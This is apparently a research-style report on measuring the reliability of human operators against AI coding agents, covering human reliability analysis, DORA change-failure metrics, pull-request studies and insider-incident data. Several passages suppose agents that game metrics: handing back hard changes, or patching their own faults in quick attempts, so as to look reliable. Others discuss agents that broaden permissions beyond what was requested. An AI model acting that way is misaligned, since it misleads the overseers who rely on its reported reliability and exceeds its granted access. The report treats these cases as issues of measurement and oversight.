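If reliability is measured by uncorrected errors, an operator who makes ten times as many errors but corrects 90% of them is as reliable as one who corrects none. Counting only wrong commands would make the first operator look less reliable, whether that operator is a person or an agent. Some errors, such as deleting a table that has no backup, cannot be corrected even if the operator notices them.

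The error rate also depends on what counts as a step. The instructions for moving the auction site's database had eight steps, and the eight people who did the job made five mistakes in those 64 steps, or about 8% per step. But one of the steps, "configure the database properly", may take a dozen commands. If the job were divided into 50 smaller steps, the same five mistakes would give an error rate of 1.25%. A rate from one study should therefore be applied to another job only if the steps are of similar size.

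The formula also simplifies by treating errors as independent. An operator who misunderstands something often gets several steps wrong for the same reason. In the auction experiment, a duplicated name in one web server's configuration halved the number of requests served, and repeating the error on the other server cut it by about 90%. When errors cluster like this, fewer jobs contain a mistake than the formula predicts, but those that do contain more of them.

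### How human reliability analysis estimates error

Human reliability analysis estimates the probability of human error in single steps or actions. It developed largely around nuclear power, where serious accidents are too rare to learn much from counting them. In the classic approach, an analyst breaks a job into steps and, for each kind of step, looks up a nominal probability, the chance of error under ordinary conditions. The analyst then multiplies these probabilities by factors that account for bad conditions and adjusts for dependence between errors.

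THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, comes from a 1983 handbook by Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann. The handbook lists error probabilities for many specific actions. For instance, the nominal chance of skipping an item in a written procedure of more than ten items is 0.003 if the operator ticks off each item and 0.01 if not. Moderately high stress doubles these probabilities for a skilled person following a procedure step by step.

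HEART, which the British engineer Jerry Williams introduced in the 1980s, assigns a nominal error probability to each of a few general types of task. The probability is 0.003 for moving a system to a new state by following a procedure, with some checking, and 0.16 for a complex task that needs a lot of understanding and skill. HEART then gives a maximum multiplier for each bad condition, such as 11 for a shortage of time, 3 for poor information in the procedures and 1.3 for high emotional stress. The analyst judges how much of each maximum applies.

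SPAR-H, a simpler method that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2005, has two nominal error probabilities, 0.01 for working out what is wrong and 0.001 for carrying out an action. High stress doubles them, poor procedures multiply them by five, and having barely enough time multiplies them by ten.

Suppose an engineer has to change a firewall rule during an outage, under high stress, with barely enough time and poor instructions. SPAR-H gives an error probability of 0.001 × 2 × 10 × 5, or 0.1, which a correction for combining several bad conditions reduces to about 0.09. A HEART analyst might decide that 40% of the time effect and half of the procedure effect apply, and leave out stress. The multipliers are then 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5 and 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and the result is 0.003 × 5 × 2 = 0.03. A second HEART analyst who thinks all three conditions apply in full would get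 0.13. The highest of these estimates is about four times the lowest, although all three are for the same task.

Dependence matters most when one person checks another's work. THERP's nominal chance that a checker misses an error in a routine check with written instructions is 0.1, which assumes that the checker's errors are independent of the operator's. If the two share an office, a misunderstanding or a habit of trusting each other, the checker is more likely to miss the errors the operator makes. THERP has five levels of dependence, each with a formula that adjusts the checker's nominal miss probability *N*.

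| Dependence | Formula | Chance the checker misses an error, if *N* = 0.1 | 50-step jobs with a remaining mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.10 | 4.9% |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 0.145 | 7.0% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 0.23 | 11% |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 0.55 | 24% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 39% |

*The last column assumes that the operator errs on 1% of steps and that the checker reviews every step.*

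The same checker can therefore remove nearly all of the risk or almost none of it. THERP uses the same formulas for successive steps by one person, because someone who gets one step wrong may be more likely to get the next wrong. The formulas are also useful for thinking about one AI agent checking another. Two copies of one model may share the flaw that caused the error (a common-cause failure), which would put them near the bottom of the table.

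### How well the estimates match what people do

Two large studies compared such estimates with the performance of real nuclear power plant crews in simulators. In NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), 13 teams of analysts, most using different methods, predicted how 14 licensed crews would handle emergencies in a simulator in Halden, Norway. The assessors reviewed the predictions before seeing the crews' results, and the staff who analysed the crews' performance didn't see the predictions.

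Each emergency came in an easy and a hard version. In one emergency, a tube had burst inside a steam generator, and the crew had to work out which generator was leaking and isolate it. All 14 crews did this in the easy version. In the hard version, the task was the same, but the radiation readings that normally help reveal the leak had failed, and seven of the 14 crews did not complete it. An analyst would have needed a combined multiplier of about 50 to predict the observed 50% failure rate from SPAR-H's nominal value of 0.01 for diagnosis.

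The analysts had detailed descriptions of the scenarios, but their estimates for the same action still varied widely. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* puts the spread of the estimates and experimental results at close to three orders of magnitude, which is roughly the difference between an error probability of 0.0001 per step and one of 0.1. Over 50 steps, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.5% at the lower rate and more than 99% at the higher rate.

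Several teams were too optimistic about the hardest actions, which matter most for safety. Some had ignored diagnosis. Others had correctly identified what would make the action difficult but hadn't raised their error probabilities to match. None of the methods was consistently conservative, so a regulator can't treat the results of any one of them as an upper limit.

Analysts erred in the opposite direction on dependence, overestimating how likely a crew that had failed once was to fail again. Some crews failed to start an emergency form of cooling before the steam generators ran dry. Most analysts used THERP's approach and assumed that such a crew would probably fail again at the next opportunity, but every one of these crews started the cooling before the reactor core would have been damaged. NRC concluded that analysts should pay more attention to new information that reaches a crew after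 its first failure. Such information probably helps in computer operations too, since an engineer who breaks the checkout page soon gets plenty of alarms. It wouldn't help with an overly loose firewall rule, because the rule sets off no alarm.

*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up to the international study, involved nine teams of analysts and four American crews. At least two teams used each of the four methods, so the researchers could separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. This time the analysts could visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview the trainers. Their estimates varied less than in the international study and mostly ranked the actions correctly by difficulty. Forester and colleagues suggest that the plant visits may have helped, and that some analysts had learned from taking part in the earlier study. But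 teams using the same method still disagreed, and some reached similar numbers for different reasons.

These simulator studies are a weak test of the small probabilities in the methods' tables. If none of four crews fails at an action, the true failure probability could still be as high as about 50%, at the 95% confidence level. With 14 crews, it could be as high as about 19%. Neither sample is large enough to distinguish an error probability of 0.001 from one of 0.01. The studies also covered only nuclear control rooms, where operators have licences, regular simulator training and detailed emergency procedures, while few database administrators have anything comparable.

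When a company compares an agent with its staff, human reliability analysis is therefore more useful for finding risky steps than for setting the human baseline. It can show that a migration script with poor instructions and a tight deadline needs a second reviewer. But suppose an analyst estimates that people fail at a step with probability 0.003, and tests show that the agent fails with probability 0.002. The company has learned very little about which is better, because the human figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

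### Why outage surveys do not give an error rate

Surveys of outages are a much more common source of claims about human error. They usually report the share of outages that involved human error, not the rate at which people make mistakes. Suppose that operators cause 10 outages a year at a company and faulty equipment causes 30, so the operators' share is 25%. If the company buys better equipment and those 30 outages fall to 10, the operators' share rises to 50%, even though their work hasn't changed.

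The share of failures caused by operators varies between studies. *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?* (Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson, 2003) cites two studies by Jim Gray of Tandem computers, which were designed to keep running when parts failed. Operators caused 42% of failures in the 1986 study but only 15% in the 1989 one, while the share due to software rose from 25% to 55%. Operators may have become more careful, or software may have become less reliable, and the shares alone don't show which. The share also depends on the unit of measurement. In a study of the US telephone network cited in the same paper, human error accounted for more than half of the incidents but only about 30% of the customer minutes lost.

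Oppenheimer and colleagues studied failures at three large internet services. Operator error was the leading cause of failures that users could notice at two of the three. Yet among all component failures, including those that users never noticed, hardware and software problems were more common than operator error. This is because the services had spare machines that took over when a server broke, so at one service, 296 component failures led to only 40 failures that users could notice. Spare machines protect much less against operators' mistakes, since operators often change configuration files that affect the whole service.

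Deciding what counts as operator error can also be difficult. One of the services kept its records of problems on one machine, with a copy on another. The disk holding the original failed, and later that evening an operator wiped the machine holding the copy, before anyone had realised the original was gone. The tape backups hadn't worked for a year and a half, and staff had treated fixing them as a low priority. Oppenheimer and colleagues count both the wiping and the neglected backups as operator errors, but call them understandable. They also found that operators had often filled in the problem records incorrectly, so the researchers had to read the written accounts of each incident to establish its cause.

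*Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), a report by the Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centres, found that 92% of 220 survey respondents considered human error at least a minor contributor to significant outages at their organisations over the past three years. They split almost evenly between calling it a major, a moderate and a minor contributor, so only about 31% considered it a major one. Respondents were describing their organisations' outages over three years rather than classifying each outage, so the 92% is not the share of outages caused by people. For example, a respondent whose organisation had ten outages could answer "minor contributor" because of a single mistake in one of them.

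Donnellan and colleagues treat human error as a contributing factor, not a root cause, because it is hard to isolate. A bad system update may result from a software defect, an incorrect change or a failed test. If a generator doesn't start because it was badly maintained, the outage is usually recorded as a power problem. The same difficulty will arise with agents. If an agent writes a faulty command and an engineer approves it, a survey could count the outage as human error, agent error or both.

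Staff failing to follow procedures was the most common way human error contributed, chosen by 59% of respondents. This category includes both honest errors and what might count as negligent insider incidents.

Most importantly, outage surveys leave out exposure, the total number of changes made. If two companies each had ten outages last year, nine of them involving human error, the share is 90% at both. But if one company made 1,000 changes and the other made 100,000, human error contributed to an outage in 0.9% of changes at the first and 0.009% at the second. Calculating these rates requires a record of the changes that went well, which many companies' deployment tools collect but outage surveys don't.

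## Change failure and revert rates for people and agents

The change failure rate is the share of deployments to production that need a fix, a rollback or other urgent repair. A team that deployed 200 times last quarter and had to repair ten of those deployments has a rate of 5%. Unlike outage surveys, this measure accounts for the total number of deployments. The best-known figures come from DORA, Google's research programme on how organisations build and release software, but they describe whole teams, and most teams now mix human and AI work. Comparing agents with people requires studies that record which of them wrote each change, and the recent ones appear to contradict each other.

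### How DORA measures failed changes

DORA has worded its definition of change failure rate in several ways. Harvey (2026), in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*, refers both to deployments "requiring hotfixes or rollbacks" and to deployments "causing failures in production". DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) counts changes that result in degraded service. A release that makes a page load slowly and is never repaired would count as degraded service but not as a deployment requiring a hotfix or rollback. A company comparing an agent with its staff has to choose one wording and apply it to both.

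DORA collects the figures by survey. In 2025, nearly 5,000 technology professionals reported their own teams' rates (RDEL, *What are the 2025 benchmarks for the key DORA metrics?*). The 2025 benchmarks are still current. Harvey (2026), in *Quick Check updates*, describes the April 2026 version of DORA's online self-assessment, which scores a team from 0 to 10 and compares it with the 2025 responses. Harvey suggests that team members discuss whether they agree on the answers, so presumably they sometimes disagree.

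The distribution of failure rates across teams also differs from the chance that a given change fails. Suppose one team deploys ten times and two deployments fail, while another deploys 1,000 times and 20 fail. The two teams' failure rates average 11%, but only 2.2% of all deployments failed.

The change failure rate has never fitted well with DORA's other measures. In 2014, DORA's researchers wanted to combine it with deployment frequency, the time a change takes to reach production and the time a team takes to recover from failures. Combining measures makes sense if they reflect one underlying quality, in which case they should correlate. The change failure rate did not correlate significantly with the other three, so DORA left it out of the combined measure that year. RedMonk (2025), an industry analyst firm, describes it as a consistent outlier.

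By 2024 DORA's researchers suspected that the change failure rate was a proxy for the amount of repair work a team has to do. To test this, they added the deployment rework rate, the share of deployments that are unplanned bug fixes. DORA now treats both rates as measures of instability and recovery time as a measure of speed.

The change failure rate and the rework rate can move in opposite directions. Suppose a team makes 100 planned deployments and ten fail. If each failure takes one extra deployment to fix, both rates are 10 out of 110, or 9.1%. If each takes three, and the extra deployments don't count as failures, the change failure rate falls to 7.7% while the rework rate rises to 23%. An agent that patches its own mistakes in many quick attempts could look reliable to a company that tracked only the change failure rate.

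### The size of a change and the definition of failure

Combining edits into larger deployments raises the change failure rate even if the code is no worse. If each of ten edits has an independent 1% chance of causing a failure, deploying them separately gives a rate of 1%, and deploying them together gives 9.6%.

This matters because agents often make larger changes than people. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, studied pull requests (code changes proposed for review) to infrastructure code, the files that describe an organisation's servers, networks and access rights. The median pull request changed 71 lines for people, 247 for agents that disclosed their authorship and 302 for agents that did not. The gap may be smaller or absent in general software, where Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description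 Alignment*, found medians of 90 lines for agents and 88 for people.

The definition of failure can affect the measured rate even more than size does. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, measured how often merged agent changes later needed a fix. They first counted every bug fix that developers merged into the same project within 30 days and that edited at least one of the same files, which gave a rate of 22.9%. Human annotators and an AI judge then checked whether each fix repaired the specific agent change, and the rate dropped to 4.5%.

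Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also found that, within a project, an agent change with ten times as many commits (saved steps of work) before merging had 6.1 times the odds of later needing a verified fix, after allowing for the number of files. A company that gives its agent only quick jobs should therefore expect a lower failure rate than it would see on longer ones.

### AI in the human baseline

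Few current change failure rates describe people working without AI. Google Cloud states that 90% of DORA's respondents use AI at work. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that AI-assisted development more than doubled the number of changes Spotify merged per month, and that the company reviewed its quality and reliability controls as a result. In Barrak and colleagues' data, agents opened or contributed to fewer than 100 infrastructure pull requests a month before May 2025. A year later the monthly figure was 8,057, about 23% of the total.

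This mixed baseline suits a company whose staff use AI. But if AI assistance has made human work less stable, the baseline sets an easier standard for the agent than it would have a few years ago. Records from before AI assistants would avoid this problem, although they come from older systems and tools.

DORA's surveys suggest that software delivery is less stable where AI use is higher. TechTarget reports that in 2024, DORA associated each 25% increase in an organisation's AI adoption with a 7.2% fall in delivery stability and a 1.5% fall in throughput, the volume and speed of changes. In 2025 the association with throughput turned positive, but more AI use was still associated with more instability. Of the ten outcomes DORA examined, only individual effectiveness had a stronger association with AI use than instability did.

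The 2025 effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much respondents differ from one another, so they can't be converted into a number of extra failed changes. None of the estimates is much above 0.2. Their relative sizes don't support DORA's inference that developers lose less time to instability than they gain in effectiveness, because a small increase in instability could waste more hours than a larger increase in effectiveness saves.

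It is also unclear whether AI causes the instability, because teams under pressure to release quickly may both adopt more AI and cause more failures. DORA expects the problem to be temporary for organisations that invest in testing and small changes. Harvey, in *DORA 2025*, likewise links the loss of stability to organisations with weak foundations. Google owns DORA and sells AI coding tools, so DORA has no obvious motive to exaggerate the instability, but it may have one to call it temporary.

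Even a small rise in the failure rate can be expensive when the number of changes rises too. In a worked example from DORA's 2026 report, a company goes from 50 deployments a year with a 5% failure rate to 56 with a 6% rate. If each failure causes four hours of downtime at $100,000 an hour, the yearly cost rises from $1 million to about $1.34 million. The failure rates are assumptions for the calculator, not survey results.

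### Vendors' delivery data

Companies that sell software for tracking developers' work publish figures from their customers' systems. These figures don't depend on anyone's memory, but the customers are not a random sample, and the companies profit from the problems they report.

The most alarming figures come from Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*. Despite the title, its 2026 figures are Faros's own, not DORA's. Faros attributes to AI a 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request, to about 3.4 times the previous rate. It also reports 16.2% more merged pull requests and 54% more bugs per developer. Together, the first two figures imply roughly four times as many incidents per developer, which is hard to reconcile with 54% more bugs unless the new bugs were far more serious or customers had started to record incidents differently. Without definitions of incidents and bugs,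 the 242.7% figure is weak evidence of how much more often changes fail.

Other vendors' figures look less dramatic. DX's *State of AI impact in engineering Q2 report* uses an industry benchmark of 4% for the change failure rate and finds that the rate at many organisations now swings by 3 percentage points either way. A company with swings that large would have trouble detecting a one-point difference between its agent and its staff. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) draws on more than 22 million automated build and test runs from August 2026 and reports that success rates on the main copy of the code had recovered from a five-year low. Confident Commit is the newsletter of CircleCI, which sells the system that performs these runs. A change can pass them and still fail in production, so success rates could improve while incidents got worse.

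### Comparisons of agent and human pull requests

Researchers can directly compare changes by agents and people on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, because many agents open pull requests under their own names or leave signatures. AIDev, a public dataset, collects these pull requests. Four of the five comparisons below use it, so they are much less independent than four separate samples would be. Most of the changes date from December 2024 to July 2025 and come from agents far weaker than those of late 2026.

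Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed merged changes from five commercial agents for 90 days. Later commits with revert-style messages (messages about undoing an earlier change) appeared after 11.5% of human changes and 6.1% of changes from OpenAI's Codex. The odds of such a commit were half as high for Codex as for people (odds ratio 0.50, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57). Changes from Cognition's Devin did worse than people's. Kraishan could not distinguish the other three agents from people.

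Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found the opposite for agents as a group. Within 30 days, 95 of 4,063 human changes (2.34%) needed a verified fix, compared with 74 of 2,012 agent changes (3.68%) from the same period. Agent changes therefore needed about 13 more fixes per 1,000 merged changes. Comparing changes only within the 218 projects that had both kinds gave an odds ratio of 1.62, with an interval of 1.10 to 2.39. The interval is wide because only 169 changes needed fixing.

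| Author of the change | Followed by a revert within 90 days | Odds ratio for reverts against people (95% interval) | Needed a verified fix within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.5% | | |
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 0.50 (0.44–0.57) | 5.5% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 0.90 (0.60–1.36) | 3.2% |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 1.00 (0.79–1.25) | 5.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 1.10 (0.93–1.31) | 3.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% | 1.31 (1.11–1.54) | 3.7% |

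*Reverts from Kraishan, fixes from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. The fix column covers a longer period than the comparison with people, so the human 2.34% does not belong in it. The Claude Code figure for fixes rests on only 63 changes.*

Barrak and colleagues' study is the closest to privileged tasks, because a change to infrastructure code can open a network or grant access once somebody applies it. They collected 349,156 pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026 and had AI models label most of them, with human audits to correct for labelling errors. People broadened permissions in 9.8% of their pull requests, agents that disclosed their authorship in 9.5%, and undisclosed agents in 14.2%. The researchers do not consider the difference between people and undisclosed agents established.

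Even if the gap were real, it would not show that agents overreach, because broadening permissions is often part of the task, as when a new service needs to read a database. Agents broadened permissions in 24.1% of their changes that extended existing infrastructure, compared with 10.4% of those that only modified settings. To detect overreach, a researcher would have to compare each new permission with what someone had asked for. In contrast, changes that might destroy stored data were more common among people (8.5%) than among undisclosed agents (4.5%), but the researchers call that label tentative because their validation sample contained only three such cases.

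Barrak and colleagues also matched 2,645 agent pull requests with human ones from the same project, at most 90 days apart. They looked for six configuration patterns that can waste resources, such as servers that are too large for their work. Agents introduced at least one of these patterns in 10.4% of pull requests and people in 10.3% (odds ratio 1.02, interval 0.83 to 1.25). This comparison is cleaner than the one on permissions because the pull requests were matched, but it is weak evidence about outages or data loss.

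In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared 2,275 merged agent changes with the same number of human changes in Python projects, using data up to November 2025. The agent changes were about as likely as the human ones to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most differences were not statistically significant. Pham and Ghaleb, however, found that developers later removed 7.33% of the functions and classes added by agents, against 4.10% of those added by people. The median time to removal was 3 days for agents and 34 for people. They suggest that this partly reflects agents' work on documentation and tests, which change quickly anyway.

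### How these results can all be true

Codex had the lowest revert rate of the five agents but the highest rate of verified fixes. A team that finds a fault can revert the whole change or repair it, and repair is more attractive if an agent can do it in minutes. For 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' changes, the same agent opened both the original change and the fix. Neither Kraishan nor Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted both reverts and fixes for the same changes, so a low revert rate may partly mean that teams repaired faulty code instead of removing it.

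Each method also has errors that could favour one side. Kraishan searched the history of each change's most-edited file for revert-style messages, so a revert of somebody else's change to a busy file may have counted against the wrong author. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched for fixes among the changes in AIDev, which includes only a sample of human pull requests. People wrote 89% of the fixes to human changes, so the search probably missed more fixes to people's work than to agents', which may account for some of the 1.62.

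Revert rates also differ between agents, and in Kraishan's data the agents' overall rate is lower than the human rate only because of Codex. Together, the five agents have a revert rate of about 7.7%, compared with 11.5% for people. Codex made three quarters of the agents' changes, and the other four agents together have a rate of about 13%.

Different mixes of agents could also explain much of the apparent conflict between the two studies. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' comparison with people covers only changes merged by about the end of May 2025, so that each had 30 days of follow-up. OpenAI released Codex that same month, so the comparison must contain few Codex changes. It probably contains many from Devin, the agent that did worse than people on reverts as well.

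The projects differ as well. Kraishan's human changes come from 810 projects, which also had 9,750 agent pull requests. But the revert comparison includes 17,756 changes from Codex alone, so at least 8,000 of them come from projects with no human changes in the sample. If those projects revert changes less often, Codex looks better than it is. Barrak and colleagues show how large such effects can be. Maintainers, the people who run a project, merged 87.4% of undisclosed agents' pull requests and 78.9% of people's. But within the same projects, and after adjusting for size and date, they merged the agents' work 4 percentage points less often than people's. Undisclosed agents tended to work in projects that accept more changes from everyone. Maintainers merged 86.2% of people's pull requests in those projects, compared with 75.6% elsewhere.

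Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that developers use agents mainly for repetitive, well-structured tasks. This should lower agents' failure rates, just as routine work made the agent look more reliable in the example of the company with 40 operators. But Pham and Ghaleb classed 43% of agent pull requests as new features, compared with 28% of human ones. New features are probably riskier than documentation, so it is hard to say whether the agents' overall mix of tasks was easier.

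Revert rates exclude faulty changes that reviewers reject before merging. In Kraishan's sample, maintainers merged 76% of people's pull requests, 54% of Devin's and 43% of Copilot's. If maintainers rejected the worst ones, the revert rates for Devin and Copilot understate how often their pull requests were faulty. However, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected clear agent failures. Many of the others may have been duplicates or no longer needed.

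Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agent pull requests had no recorded human review, while Kraishan found that Copilot's pull requests averaged 3.6 human reviews each. The agents' change failure and revert rates therefore reflect different amounts of protection from human review, depending on the product, and can't show how an agent would do without reviewers.

Some work counted as human is actually done by bots or AI agents, which makes the comparison less accurate. In Barrak and colleagues' data, automation bots, which mostly update version numbers, opened about a third of the pull requests that looked human. Of the rest, 12.3% contained traces of AI agents. If people's true failure rate were 2% and agents' were 4%, a "human" group with 12.3% agent work would fail at 2.25%, and agents would look 1.8 times as likely to fail instead of twice. Undisclosed agent work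 therefore makes the two groups look more alike, which can hide a real difference but can't explain why two studies found opposite results. It was probably a smaller problem for the AIDev studies, because most of their data come from before undisclosed agent work became common.

### What a fair field comparison would need

All of these studies are observational, because developers chose which changes to give to agents. Statistical adjustment can account for project, size and date, but not for a developer's hunch that a change is too delicate for an agent. A company could remove this problem by listing the changes that either an agent or a person may carry out, sorting them by type and risk, and assigning each one at random.

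Every change should count towards the group it was assigned to, even if the agent hands it back. Suppose a company assigns 1,000 changes to its staff and 1,000 to an agent, and 200 in each group are hard. The staff fail on 10 of their 800 easy changes and 30 of their hard ones, or 4% overall. The agent hands back its hard changes and fails on 24 of the easy ones, which is 3% of those it completed. That looks better than the staff's 4%, but the agent failed more than twice as often on easy changes. If people then do the 200 hard changes and fail on 30, the agent's group has 54 failures, or 5.4%.

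Changes to one system can also affect each other. If an agent leaves a configuration file in a confusing state, the next engineer to edit it may cause an outage that counts against the human group. Assigning whole services or weeks to agents or people, rather than single changes, reduces this problem but needs more data.

Reviewers should apply the same checks to changes from people and agents, ideally without knowing who wrote each change. Someone who also doesn't know the author should then judge the outcomes. The company should count reverts, verified fixes and production incidents separately over the same period, and check each change for actions nobody requested. It should also record which version of the agent made each change and how much AI help the staff used. Otherwise it could be comparing an agent with people who delegated the work to that agent.

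Few companies would randomly assign their most dangerous changes to people or agents, so even a well-run trial would mostly cover routine ones. For dangerous changes, the best available field evidence is probably matched pairs like those of Barrak and colleagues, with the type and risk of each change recorded before its outcome is known. Controlled tests on copies of real systems can include dangerous changes without putting the real systems at risk, although people and agents may behave differently on copies.

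## Incident records for human insiders and AI agents

Incident records are the main source on how people and agents behave when real data is at stake. They are often the only evidence about the worst events, such as an administrator stealing customer records or an agent deleting a live database. But they contain almost nothing about work that went well, so failure rates are difficult to calculate from them for people and even harder for agents.

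### What the insider datasets count

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* from the telecoms company Verizon draws on cases between November 2024 and October 2025 from police forces, forensic firms, law firms, insurers and Verizon's own investigators. It lists 22,624 breaches, meaning incidents in which data is known to have reached an unauthorised party. Verizon classes 766 (3.4%) as privilege misuse, where insiders intentionally abuse their access, and 1,750 (7.7%) as errors, such as sending data to the wrong person.

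Convenience was a motive in 60% of the misuse breaches, compared with 33% for financial gain. In a typical convenience case, an employee emails company data to a personal account to keep working at home. Verizon excludes cases with no recorded motive from such percentages, and there may be many of them. For comparison, its breakdown of misuse by job covers only 89 of the 766 breaches. Ordinary users committed 54% of those 89, so the administrators and developers whom an agent might replace make up only part of a small sample.

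Most operational failures don't appear in the breach figures. An engineer who deletes a customer database hasn't exposed any data, so the deletion isn't a breach. It could still count as an incident, a wider category that includes losing access to data. But Verizon's data cover 145 countries, and only seven of the 1,757 error incidents that year involved no confirmed disclosure, so the incident figures surely omit operational failures too.

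Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), sponsored by the insider-risk vendor DTEX, counts incidents per organisation instead. It reports yearly averages of 13.8 incidents from negligent insiders, 6.3 from malicious insiders and 5.3 from credential theft, based on interviews with 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations. Credential theft, in which an outsider uses an employee's stolen password, is weak evidence of how reliable insiders are. Negligence includes forgetting to install software updates. Verizon would count such a lapse only if a breach followed, and would then probably classify it as an outside attack.

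The three averages sum to 25.4 incidents per organisation, but the study's total of 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations gives an average of 21.2. This may be because each average covers only the organisations that had that type of incident, which would make the sum too high. The study's average yearly cost of $19.5 million per organisation is the sum of each average multiplied by its cost per incident, so it could also be too high, by about a fifth.

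Verizon and Ponemon classify policy violations differently, so it is largely a coincidence that carelessness is a little over twice as common as deliberate misuse in both datasets (1,750 to 766 in Verizon's and 13.8 to 6.3 in Ponemon's). Ponemon counts employees who ignore data-handling policies as negligent, a definition that would cover most of Verizon's convenience cases. If 60% of all 766 misuse breaches were counted as negligence instead, Verizon's ratio would rise to about seven to one.

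### Why neither dataset gives a rate per privileged action

Neither dataset records exposure. The organisations Ponemon studied range from fewer than 500 employees to more than 75,000. An average of 6.3 malicious incidents a year would be 1.3 per 100 employees at a company with 500 people, but 0.008 per 100 at one with 75,000. These rates would also count all employees, most of whom never touch a production system.

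All 354 organisations in Ponemon's sample had experienced at least one significant insider event, so its averages don't describe organisations in general. Suppose only 40% of organisations have such an event in a given year and the rest have no insider incidents. An average of 25.4 incidents among the 40% would then be an average of 10.2 across all organisations. Agents that caused 15 incidents a year would look better than human insiders if compared with the 25.4 average, but worse if compared with 10.2.

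Verizon's percentages can mislead in the same way as outage surveys. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) shows privilege misuse falling from 8% of breaches in 2024 to 7% in 2025 and 3% in 2026. But the 2026 edition includes more breaches than any before it, so a rise in outside attacks may explain part of the fall. Verizon attributes some of the decline to changes in who contributes cases and how well they detect malicious insiders.

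Insiders are hard to detect because they mostly use access they are supposed to have. Verizon reports that reviewing the recent activity of people with sensitive access when they leave a company has caught numerous breaches. A company that introduces such reviews will record more insider incidents even if its staff behave no worse than before.

Agents are usually easier to monitor than people, because the program that runs an agent can log every command. Suppose people and an agent each exceed their authority ten times in 10,000 changes, and the company detects nine of the agent's cases but only three of the people's. The agent would have three times as many recorded incidents, although the true rates are equal.

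### Two human records with a denominator

Records of the FBI's searches of intercepted communications come much closer to providing an incident rate per privileged action. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant, and FBI staff may search the results for information about Americans if they follow certain rules. The Justice Department checks whether the searches followed those rules.

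*Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a US government fact sheet, gives a compliance rate of 98.9% for the reviewed searches. Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) reports 98.6% from the Justice Department's inspector general, and the Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, cites 98.5% from the government's privacy oversight board. People therefore broke the rules in about 1.1% to 1.5% of searches. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reports 7,413 searches for 2025, of which roughly 80 to 110 would be improper at those rates. The inspector general found that most noncompliant searches were administrative mistakes such as typing errors, so most were probably unintentional.

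However, these people work under strong safeguards. The DOJ inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) followed several years of documented problems, including many improper searches. The inspector general notes that compliance improved after the FBI allowed only attorneys to approve these searches. A fair test of an agent would require the same attorney approval for its searches.

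The safeguards may also have discouraged legitimate work. Searches fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, and the privacy board worries that staff have become reluctant to make legitimate searches. An AI agent could similarly achieve a low failure rate by often handing work back.

Even the FBI's count of searches is incomplete. Just Security's *Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* points out that the bureau neither tracked nor audited one category of searches, so the true compliance rate is unknown. If there were 2,000 such searches and 10% of them broke the rules, the overall failure rate would rise from 1.1% to 3%.

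Rates of deliberate betrayal are measured per person-year, and espionage is a well-documented example. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) describes a US defence research centre's database of 173 Americans involved in espionage between 1947 and 2007, about three a year. If an average of 2 to 5 million people held US security clearances over those 61 years, their total exposure was 122 to 305 million person-years, which gives a rate of 0.6 to 1.4 known spies per million person-years. The true rate would be ten times higher if the centre knew of only one spy in ten.

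| Share of spies in the database | 5 million people with clearances | 2 million people with clearances |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| One in ten | 6 | 14 |

*Spies per million person-years. The numbers of people with clearances and the shares of spies detected are assumptions.*

The highest estimate is 25 times the lowest. All four also assume that everyone in the database held a clearance, which may not be true. For comparison, Cato Institute research identifies 1,485 people convicted of espionage or related offences in the US from 1990 to 2019, and puts the yearly rate at about 1 in 6.5 million people, or 0.15 per million. The general population's rate is probably lower mainly because most people have no secrets to pass on.

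At one case per million person-years, a company with 40 operators would have one spy every 25,000 years on average. Broader definitions of malicious behaviour give much higher rates. If Ponemon's average organisation had 10,000 employees, its 6.3 malicious incidents would amount to 630 per million person-years. The human baseline for malicious insiders could therefore vary by a factor of several hundred, depending on the definition used.

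### Risk concentrated in a few people

An average rate can also hide large differences between individuals. According to Verizon, many of its data contributors have found over the years that a small group of employees commits a large share of policy violations. One contributor, NetClean, monitors almost 270,000 work computers and found that about 1 in 500 employees had used a work computer to view extremist, violent or exploitative material. Verizon thinks this could make them easier to blackmail, but it is at most a risk factor, and Verizon gives no figure for how many later harm their employer.

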